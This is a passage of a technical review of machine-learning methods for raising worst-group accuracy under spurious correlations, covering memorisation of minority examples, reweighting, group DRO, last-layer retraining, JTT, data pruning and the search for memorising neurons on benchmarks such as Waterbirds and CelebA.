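# Suppressing spurious memorisation during training to raise worst-group accuracy: pruning, neuron-level regularisation and the evidence

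## Worst-group accuracy, spurious features and memorised exceptions

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the correct label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a model can do well at telling the two animals apart by using the ground. It will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) cites a medical example, in which networks for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on whether the patient was standing or lying down.

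A large neural network can correctly classify a training photograph of a cow on a beach by memorising that one photograph. Training accuracy then looks perfect even though the network has not learned to recognise cows. Several research groups are trying to find the parts of a network that memorise such examples and to remove, reserve or penalise them, hoping that the network will learn to recognise the animal instead.

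### Groups and the accuracy of the worst one

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It searches for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

θ_ERM = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

Here x_i is an input, y_i is its label, and the loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the right label. Because the formula averages over examples, a kind of example that makes up 1% of the data contributes only 1% of the terms, and a network can do poorly on it without raising the average loss much.

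A spurious attribute is a feature, such as a water background, that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the data by label and attribute together. All examples that share one label and one attribute value form a group, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. A minority group is one in which the usual link between attribute and label breaks and which is rare in training. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the test accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

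WGA = min over groups g of (share of test examples in g that the model labels correctly)

Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, express the same target as minimising the largest expected error in any group. Computing WGA requires a recorded attribute for every test example. Some methods also use group labels in training, some use them only in validation (the held-out examples that researchers use to choose settings and stopping points), and some use them in neither.

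### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds are ocean or lakes for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of the images in each class have the matching background. CelebA consists of celebrity faces. The task is to classify whether the person is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a method for inferring groups without labels, lists the size of every group.

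| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds: landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA: non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA: non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA: blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
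| CelebA: blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images and CelebA has 162,770. The Waterbirds test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, because otherwise the rare groups would be too small to measure. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight the four test accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set when they report average accuracy on Waterbirds. The CelebA test set is not balanced in this way. The group that usually scores worst has 180 test images, so an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of almost four percentage points from the size of the group alone.

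The two datasets, though usually paired, also differ in how strongly the spurious attribute is tied to the label. In Waterbirds the background nearly determines the label. In CelebA the rule "women are blond, men are not" would get only 55.1% of the training images right, while answering "not blond" every time gets 85.1%, because most of the women are not blond either. A network has to use hair to do well on CelebA, and gender probably only affects the doubtful cases. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, measures the association between attribute and label with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, and reports 0.87 for Waterbirds and 0.31 for CelebA.

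Four other datasets recur:

- MultiNLI holds pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither; negation words such as "never" go with contradiction.
- MetaShift, in the version common here, asks for cats or dogs, with cats more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors.
- MIMIC-CXR is a set of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, with the patient's race and gender as the attributes and the presence of any abnormality as the label.
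- ISIC is an archive of skin-lesion photographs for telling malignant from benign, in which coloured patches lie beside many of the benign lesions.

Yang and colleagues classify MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR as cases of attribute imbalance, meaning that some attribute values are rare, and not as cases of spurious correlation. A gain on either dataset is therefore weaker evidence about shortcuts than a gain on Waterbirds.

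### A classifier that sees only the background

A Waterbirds classifier that predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water and "landbird" otherwise correctly classifies the 3,498 landbirds on land and the 1,057 waterbirds on water. That is 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, but it misclassifies all 240 minority images.

If the classifier also memorises those 240 exceptions, each by some accidental detail such as the angle of a branch, its training accuracy rises to 100%. A new picture of a gull in a bamboo forest does not contain the memorised branch, so the classifier relies on the background and predicts "landbird". Test accuracy stays near 100% on the majority groups and near zero on the minority ones. The weighted average that Sagawa and colleagues use would be 95%, which looks good, but WGA would be about zero.

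Real networks are less extreme. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, with ERM until it fitted 100% of the Waterbirds training images. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. A classifier that used only the background would score 0% on that group, so the network must be using the bird to some extent. On CelebA, test accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group, although training accuracy on the worst group was 99.9%.

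Networks don't always memorise the exceptions. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues start from an ERM network that correctly classifies only 47.8% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land in training, compared with more than 97% for both majority groups. Its test accuracies on the two minority groups are 35.7% and 57.0%. Much of the network's difficulty with minority images therefore already appears in training, as a failure to fit them rather than as memorisation.

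The ERM baseline varies widely between papers. On Waterbirds, its WGA is 35.7% for You and colleagues, 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues, 72.6% in one comparison by Bayat and colleagues and 76.8% in *ExMap*. Differences in training length and stopping rule probably explain part of the spread. An improvement over ERM therefore means little unless the reader knows which ERM baseline was used.

### What counts as memorisation

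Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the word a definition that one can measure. For a training procedure A, a dataset S and its i-th example:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[model trained on S labels x_i correctly] − Pr[model trained on S without example i labels x_i correctly]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. An ordinary landbird on land scores near 0, because the network would have learned the answer from thousands of similar pictures without it. A picture that the network gets right only because it was in the training set scores near 1. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score passes a fixed threshold, for example 0.5.

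Estimating the score directly with reasonable precision for each of 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) instead trains a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every example compares the models trained on it with those that were not. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, about 32% of training examples scored 0.3 or more.

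Most papers on spurious features skip this and look at the gap between training and test accuracy. Feldman shows that the average memorisation score equals the expected gap, provided that training and test examples come from the same distribution. For the background classifier, the 240 exceptions score about 1 and all other training examples about 0, which gives an average of 0.05. Its gap is five points on test data with the same mixture as the training data. On the actual Waterbirds test set, where half the images are minority images, the same classifier has a gap of 50 points without having memorised anything more.

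Measuring the gap inside a single group removes that distortion, but the result is still an average. A 40-point gap could mean that the network memorised 40% of the images outright, or that it relies slightly on having seen each one. The score can also miss memorised images when the training set contains near-duplicates, because removing one of a nearly identical pair changes little and neither looks memorised.

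You et al. use "memorisation" for accurate prediction of minority examples in training that does not carry over to the test. Bayat et al. come closer to Feldman's quantity. They estimated how much training on each Waterbirds image raises the probability of its correct label, using an approximation that avoids retraining, and found higher values in the minority groups than in the majority groups under ERM. This supports the idea that networks memorise minority images to an unusual degree, although the estimates only approximate Feldman's quantity.

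Memorisation can also help a network generalise. When Feldman and Zhang removed the ImageNet examples with high memorisation scores, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, against 2.6 for an equally large random set. Feldman argues that real data contain many rare kinds of example, and that memorising one example helps the network classify the next of its kind. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise current work for grouping such valid but unusual examples with errors in the data. Minority images in Waterbirds are valid, because the label is right and the bird is in the picture. A method that makes the network forget them therefore removes its best evidence that the background is an unreliable cue.

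### Neurons, pruning and masks

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after replacing a negative value with zero. In a convolutional network, the common type for images, the corresponding unit is the channel, which this literature also calls a neuron. A channel slides one small filter across the whole image and produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs.

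*The Silent Majority*, a set of slides by You, Dai and colleagues on the same project, illustrates the scale with a convolutional layer that has 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3×3 filters. That layer has 256 neurons with 2,304 weights each.

Pruning means setting chosen weights or neurons to zero. A mask records the choice as a list of ones (keep) and zeros (remove), and pruning multiplies each weight by its mask entry. For example, the mask (1, 0, 1) turns the weights (0.4, −1.2, 0.7) into (0.4, 0, 0.7). The weights or neurons that remain form a subnetwork. A mask over neurons needs only one entry for all 2,304 weights of a channel. Once those weights are zero, the channel gives the same output for every image, so it can no longer help distinguish between images.

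Some researchers hypothesise that a small set of neurons holds the minority training examples, and call this spurious memorisation. They look for critical neurons, whose removal changes accuracy on minority training examples far more than on majority ones. Feldman and Zhang's conclusion that most memorisation happens in the deeper layers, before the final classification step, is relevant to where these neurons might be. They reached it after trying to save computation by retraining only the last layer on each random subset, using features from a network that had already seen all the data. This method completely failed to detect memorised examples.

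Suppose someone finds the background classifier's memorising neurons and zeroes them. The network then gives the 240 exceptions the label that their background suggests. Training accuracy drops to 95.0%, and minority test accuracy stays near zero because removing the neurons teaches the network nothing about birds. WGA can rise only if the network already contains usable bird features that the memorising neurons were overriding, or if it trains further and reduces the renewed loss on the exceptions by using features of the bird.

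Bayat and colleagues give the second route some support in a small simulation. Their model first learned an easy spurious feature. When the inputs had no individual quirks to memorise, it later switched to the true feature and generalised well. When they did, it memorised the exceptions, the loss went to zero and it never switched.

Sagawa and colleagues found contrary evidence when they trained the Waterbirds network by ERM with a penalty on large weights 10,000 times the usual strength, which kept it from fitting the training set perfectly. The network misclassified most of the exceptions even in training, where its worst-group accuracy was 35.7%. Its worst-group test accuracy was 21.3%, far below the 60.0% of the network that had fitted every training example. Such a strong, unselective penalty weakens the whole network, including its good features. Methods that target particular neurons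 are meant to be more selective. The question for each of them is whether acting on the neurons that store the exceptions makes the network learn the right feature or only makes it stop classifying the exceptions correctly.

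## Group-robust baselines: reweighting, group DRO and last-layer retraining

Several methods for raising WGA are older than the search for memorising neurons, and most are simple. An intervention on neurons has to beat them to be worth the extra work. The simplest methods change only how much each training image counts.

### Reweighting and subsampling

Reweighting by group multiplies the loss on each example by a weight that depends only on the example's group g:

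minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ w_g(i) ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i), with w_g = n / n_g

Here n is the size of the training set, n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and g(i) is the group of example i. Each group's total weight is n_g × n/n_g = n, so all groups count equally. In practice, researchers often get the same effect by sampling. Sagawa and colleagues drew from each group with equal probability, so on Waterbirds each group supplies about a quarter of the images drawn. The figures below assume an epoch (one round of training) of 4,795 draws.

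| Waterbirds group | Training images | Weight n/n_g | Expected draws of each image per epoch | Images left after subsampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.37 | 0.34 | 56 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 26.1 | 6.5 | 56 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 85.6 | 21.4 | 56 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 4.54 | 1.13 | 56 |

Balancing the groups gives each picture of a waterbird on land as much weight as 62 pictures of landbirds on land. But showing a network the same 56 pictures of waterbirds on land 21 times per epoch also makes it more likely to memorise them.

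Subsampling avoids the repetition by randomly discarding images until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds that leaves 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. Each class is then split evenly between water and land backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the label.

On Waterbirds, subsampling by group throws away 95% of the data but works about as well as reweighting by group or group DRO, the more elaborate method described below. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. Subsampling reached a WGA of 89.1%, reweighting 87.6% and group DRO 87.1%, which are differences within the noise. On MultiNLI, group DRO was clearly ahead, at 78.0% against 69.6% for reweighting and 68.9% for subsampling. Idrissi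 and colleagues suggest that negation words help with only a small share of the sentence pairs, so forcing full balance does more harm than good.

Long training weakens reweighting more than subsampling. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Without regularisation, logistic regression on separable data converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it. Multiplying their losses by positive weights does not change which examples those are, so the weights eventually have no effect. Subsampling still has an effect because it deletes some of those examples. Deep networks seem to behave similarly. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, WGA averaged over four datasets fell by 12 points for reweighting and by 1.5 for subsampling.

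In their toy problem, each input has one core feature, one spurious feature that the model learns faster, and 1,200 noise features. ERM used the spurious feature for the majority examples and the noise features to memorise the minority examples. With reweighting, the model used the core feature only if training stopped at the right moment. Early stopping may turn reweighting into a kind of subsampling. The best reweighted Waterbirds model was trained for three epochs. At the sampling rates in the table, about a third of the landbirds on land would not have been sampled by then, while each waterbird on land would have been sampled about 64 times.

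*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to equalise group sizes can lower the worst-group error of a maximum-margin linear classifier when the data have heavy tails. A larger sample from a heavy-tailed distribution tends to contain more extreme points, which can move the maximum-margin boundary.

Balancing the two classes instead of the four groups requires no group labels in training. Reweighting by class gave 86.1% on Waterbirds, but subsampling by class gave only 82.4%, less than ERM. Subsampling cuts the 3,682 landbirds to 1,113, the number of waterbirds, and leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, which are a minority group.

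ERM reached 85.5% in this comparison, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for a network trained to convergence. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point of every method, including ERM, by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, WGA averaged over the four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Much of a method's score can therefore depend on group labels even if it needs them "only for validation".

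### Group DRO

Reweighting fixes the weights in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts them during training so that the group with the highest loss gets the most attention. Its objective replaces the average loss of ERM with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i) over the examples i in group g

The maximum is awkward to optimise on small batches of data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore rewrite it with a weight q_g for each group, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1:

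minimise over θ, maximise over q: Σ q_g L_g(θ)

For a fixed network, the best choice of q puts all the weight on the worst group, so the two forms are equivalent. The algorithm moves towards that choice gradually:

1. Start with equal weights, which on Waterbirds means q_g = 0.25.
2. Take a training example from some group g and compute its loss ℓ.
3. Multiply q_g by exp(η ℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1 again.
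4. Update the network by a gradient step on that loss, scaled by q_g.

With η = 0.1, a waterbird on land with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight from 0.25 to 0.289 and lowers the other three to 0.237. An easy landbird with a loss of 0.05 raises its group's weight only to 0.251. Over many steps, the weight builds up on the groups the network still gets wrong. An earlier algorithm switched to the group with the worst average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their gradual version takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training, and they prove that it converges when the loss is convex.

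Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, some fixed weighting of the data always has the group DRO solution among its minimisers. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they give a counterexample with two data points. The best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any weighted average of the two losses leads to a worst case of 1.0. In their experiments, fixed weights came fairly close to group DRO in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI, fixed weights reached only 64.8%, below ERM, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

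### Why group DRO needs regularisation

A network that fits every training example almost perfectly has a loss near zero in every group, so the maximum over groups is also near zero and group DRO has nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by training with standard settings until convergence, with an L2 penalty (on the squared size of the weights) 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength, and with early stopping. The table gives WGA on the test set.

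| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

The cells are blank because a stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI. In the standard setting, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA and improved it by less than a point on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues say it helped little on any of the three datasets, but they report a 17-point gain on Waterbirds. Perhaps the group weights led the network to rely more on bird features before the loss fell to zero.

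Combining group DRO with strong regularisation, an approach from 2019, is the oldest way of limiting memorisation to raise WGA. Regularisation does not work by itself. Under ERM, the penalised network no longer fitted the rare examples, and WGA fell. With the same penalty, group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds at 97.5%, presumably by fitting the rare examples with features that generalise better than memorised details.

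Even with the penalty, accuracy for the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant tuned on validation data. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the small groups. WGA rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

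### Retraining only the last layer

All of the methods so far assume that the network has to train differently. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ordinary training already produces good features of the bird, and that the fault lies in how the last layer combines them. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has five steps:

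1. Train a network by ERM on the whole training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. In a ResNet-50, the frozen part turns each image into 2,048 numbers, its features.
3. Build a small group-balanced set from the validation data by keeping all of the smallest group and sampling the other groups down to its size. On Waterbirds this gives 4 × 133 = 532 images.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
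5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten different random subsets and average the resulting weights.

Step 4 solves the following problem, where z_i holds the features of image i and y_i is +1 or −1:

minimise over w and b: Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i (w·z_i + b))) + λ Σ |w_j|

The second sum is the L1 penalty. Unlike an L2 penalty, it tends to set weights to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it because they had few images relative to the number of features and wanted the classifier to drop irrelevant features. They tuned only the penalty's strength, λ.

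DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. It needs no group labels for the training set, but it fits the last layer to validation examples that have them, so it relies on those labels more than methods that use them only to choose settings. Refitting the last layer on the training examples works less well, possibly because the network has memorised them and its features for them are unrepresentative.

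The best evidence that the features are good comes from a test without retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues took networks trained on ordinary Waterbirds images and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. WGA rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Another network, trained without any minority images, scored 38.4% on the normal test and 94% on grey backgrounds.

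On Waterbirds, then, an ERM network already contains the bird features it would need if someone deleted its memorising neurons. The second network also shows that a network can learn those features without the exceptions. However, all of these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. In experiments without this pretraining, on images with a simple digit above a harder object, a new last layer could usually still recover the object. It did badly when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the object was a photograph of a car or truck.

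Useful features can also be lost before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore retrain the classifier on features selected from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Is last-layer retraining a form of pruning?

DFR with an L1 penalty sets some last-layer weights to zero, which prunes the corresponding neurons because they no longer influence the prediction. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on average 65% of the weights were zero on Waterbirds and 96% on ISIC, the skin-lesion dataset. They also examined heatmaps of the image regions that activate individual neurons. Some of the neurons that DFR had pruned responded to the coloured patches beside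 benign lesions, and some of those with large weights responded to the lesion itself. But DFR also kept neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

They define the worst group as the one on which ERM does worst and keep tracking that group after retraining, so their accuracy figures need some care. On ISIC, that group is malignant lesions without a patch, where accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, which made them the new worst group. By the usual definition, WGA rose by 13 points, not 21.

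*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), a later study by the same group, tests the pruning account by giving each neuron a spurious score. This is the share of the neuron's highlighted image region that falls on the patch or background, averaged over 50 training images. A neuron that scores 1 responds only to the spurious region. If DFR mainly removed spurious neurons, the remaining neurons should have a lower average score. On a ResNet-18, DFR zeroed 80% of the last-layer weights on ISIC and raised WGA from 37% to 71%, but the average score fell only from 0.40 to 0.39. On Waterbirds, it zeroed 52% and raised WGA from 46% to 82%, while the average score fell from 0.45 to 0.42. Zeroing only the ISIC neurons that scored above 0.7, without retraining, raised WGA from 37% to 40%.

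DFR prunes heavily, but it does not seem to target the spurious neurons. The number of zeroed weights is weak evidence of targeting, because an L1 penalty also removes neurons that merely duplicate others. Most of the gain probably comes from new weights on the remaining neurons, which can cancel the background's influence without removing the neurons that encode it. The evidence is incomplete, though, because an unweighted average score would miss a shift of weight from background neurons to bird neurons if both kinds survived.

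### Guessing the groups

Group labels are expensive, and annotators must know what the spurious attribute is before they can label it. Some methods therefore estimate which training examples belong to the minority groups.

The best known is Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. It first trains a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples that this network gets wrong, the error set E. It then trains a second network from the start with the errors upweighted:

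minimise over θ: λ Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i) over i in E + Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i) over i not in E

Training of the first network must stop early, before it memorises the exceptions and leaves E empty. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked well. JTT reached a WGA of 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ERM in the same study and 91.4% for group DRO.

The error set caught 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. The published rates imply a set of roughly 257 images, more than half of which are waterbirds on water, a majority group. These are probably there because waterbirds are the rarer class, and removing them lowered WGA to 80.7%. When Liu and colleagues instead replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group, WGA barely changed, at 86.0%. JTT thus seems to work by rebalancing groups and classes, and it matters little which individual images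 the first network misclassified.

JTT still relies on group labels for validation. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy, WGA on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 62.5%, below that of the tuned ERM network. A tenth of the validation set was enough to prevent the drop, but with a twentieth, which would hold about seven waterbirds on land, WGA was 76.0%. Delzer and Bender (2026) had the same difficulty in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which tested group DRO and DFR on small datasets whose validation images were as skewed as the training images. Choosing settings became unreliable with so few minority images to validate on.

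Other methods look for the exceptions after training has finished. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, compute the average feature vector of each class and treat an example as a minority one if it lies closer to the average of another class than to that of its own. In August 2026, Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposed an even simpler test, which uses no group labels for training or validation:

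1. Train a network by ERM until it converges.
2. Blur every training image with a fixed filter 21 pixels wide, about a tenth of the image width.
3. Flag each image whose predicted label changes.
4. Split each class into flagged and unflagged images, which gives four pseudo-groups on Waterbirds.
5. Retrain from the original starting weights, drawing equally from the four pseudo-groups.

The blur flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because the majority groups are much larger, they still accounted for 293 of the 462 flagged images. Retraining raised WGA from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. This is more than four fifths of the gain achieved with those labels.

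Kumar's explanation is that the network classifies majority images by a shared rule that survives blurring, but memorises each exception by fragile details that do not. Another possible explanation is that blurring removes the fine detail of the bird and leaves the broad colours of the background. A network that correctly recognises a duck in a forest by its bill would then change its answer once the bill was blurred, without having memorised anything. Testing minority images outside the training set would help to separate the two explanations, because the network cannot have memorised those. The results also come from a single run on one dataset, with one blur width and no matched comparison with JTT or similar methods.

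### Removing the hardest training examples

In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) delete training examples instead of reweighting them. They designed the method for weak spurious signals, where only a small part of a class carries the spurious feature and that part cannot be identified from a network's errors. Their main example is telling men from women in CelebA. In the training set, one man in ten wears glasses and no woman does. The trained network then misclassifies many women with glasses.

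The procedure trains a network briefly, scores each example's difficulty by the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, and removes the same share of the hardest examples from every class before training again. It needs no group labels. It is based on an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Mulchandani and Kim drew a line through 100 images of one class, 0.2% of the training set, and later drew the same line through test images of another class. The network misclassified almost all of those test images when the 100 training images were the hardest of their class, and almost none when they were the easiest. An easy image already has a low loss from its real content, so the network gains little by using the line. On the glasses task, removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses raised WGA substantially, while removing up to 97%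 of them, starting with the easiest, had no effect.

In Waterbirds, by contrast, the background is such a strong signal that the hardest images are mostly the exceptions, which the same procedure would delete. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) likewise found that existing algorithms for pruning training data can produce highly biased classifiers. To avoid deleting the exceptions in Waterbirds and MultiNLI, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels and prune the hardest examples only within the groups that carry the spurious feature. WGA reached 90.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 74.8% for ERM, and 75.9% on MultiNLI, compared with 65.9%. On Waterbirds they also trim the two classes to equal size, which may account for part of the gain there. The pruned hard images come from the majority groups, so WGA rises on Waterbirds even though all 56 waterbirds on land remain in the training set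 for the network to memorise.

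## Locating the neurons that minority examples depend on

The baselines above raise WGA without locating the neurons that let a network fit its rare examples. Two research groups have looked for those neurons in networks trained with ERM. You et al. rank every neuron in the network and disable the top few. Nanfack and Belilovsky take one training image at a time and search for the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the network's prediction. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) introduced that search and used it mainly on mislabelled images.

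### Ranking neurons by gradient or weight norm

You and colleagues write the weights of neuron i as a vector z_i. For each group j, they compute the gradient of the group's loss with respect to that vector:

v(i, j) = ∂L(f(θ, D_j)) / ∂z_i

Here f is the network, θ its weights, D_j the training images in group j, and L the cross-entropy loss. The length of the gradient, ‖v(i, j)‖₂, measures how strongly the group's loss responds to a small change in the neuron. The alternative ranking uses the length of the weight vector, ‖z_i‖₂, and requires no images or group labels.

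The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by ERM.
2. Take the k neurons with the largest gradient norm or the largest weight norm, usually with k from 1 to 3.
3. Zero them with a mask m_j, without retraining the network.
4. Record how far the training accuracy of group j moves:

Δacc(j) = |acc(D_j, f(θ)) − acc(D_j, f(m_j ⊙ θ))|

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each weight by its mask entry. The gradient ranking differs by group, so each group's figure comes from removing that group's own top neurons. Under the weight-norm ranking, the same neurons are removed for every group.

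Zeroing up to three neurons changed training accuracy by at most 2.15 points for the majority groups and by up to 11.96 points for the minority groups. You et al. then replaced the chosen weights with small random values instead, and the changes were similar, at 0 to 2.6 points for the majority groups and 2 to 12 points for the minority groups. Adding small random noise to the existing weights had far less effect, because the neurons kept most of what they had learned.

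Zeroing a neuron that only helps the network recall particular training images should have little effect on accuracy for new images. You et al. therefore zeroed the neurons with the largest weights and compared the changes in training and test accuracy. Each cell below gives the training change, then the test change, in percentage points.

| Neurons zeroed | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
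| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 4.90 / 0.89 | 3.57 / 1.25 | 0.38 / 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.57 / 1.51 | 3.07 / 2.48 | 7.15 / 0.31 | 0.18 / 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.94 / 1.77 | 1.63 / 2.17 | 10.72 / 0.31 | 0.28 / 0.16 |

For waterbirds on land, the training shift grows to 10.72 points while the test shift stays at or below 1.25, as the hypothesis predicts. Landbirds on water fit the hypothesis less well. Their training shift shrinks as the second and third neurons are zeroed, until it is smaller than the test shift. You and colleagues also zeroed five and ten neurons, but reported only training accuracy for those runs. The shift for landbirds on water jumped to 20.72 points at five neurons and stayed near 20 at ten, while the shift for waterbirds on land was 4.55 and then 9.07. Neither majority group moved by more than 4.06 points.

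The details also depend on how one disables a neuron. Zeroing the three neurons with the largest weights changed accuracy by 1.63 points on landbirds on water and 10.72 on waterbirds on land. Re-initialising them with small random weights, which should have nearly the same effect, changed it by 10.03 and 3.54 points respectively. Both methods affect the minority groups more than the majority groups, but it isn't clear which minority group depends on these neurons.

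The two rankings partly overlap. Neurons in the top 0.01% by gradient norm cluster in the top 5% by weight norm, and vice versa. But a ResNet-50 has about 26,500 channels, so the top 0.01% is about three channels and the top 5% is more than 1,300, and the top three in each ranking may still differ. To first order, zeroing neuron i changes the group's loss by −z_i · v(i, j), which depends on the lengths of both vectors and the angle between them, while each ranking uses the length of only one.

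On CelebA, zeroing a single neuron moved training accuracy by 10.24 points for blond men, 4.85 for blond women, 2.64 for non-blond women and 0.26 for non-blond men. The shift for blond men is about 142 images, so small counts are not a problem here, but the shift for blond women is about 1,100 images. If the same neuron was zeroed for every group, as it is under the weight-norm ranking, that neuron may simply help to detect blond hair. The formula takes absolute values, so non-blond women could have gained accuracy, as expected if zeroing the neuron weakened a blond-hair detector. The CelebA results cover only training accuracy and can't separate this explanation from memorisation.

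### Where in the network the neurons lie

You et al. also ranked the neurons within each layer and zeroed the top few in each. Accuracy again changed more on the minority groups than on the majority groups. The neurons with the largest effects were in several early layers, not only in the last few.

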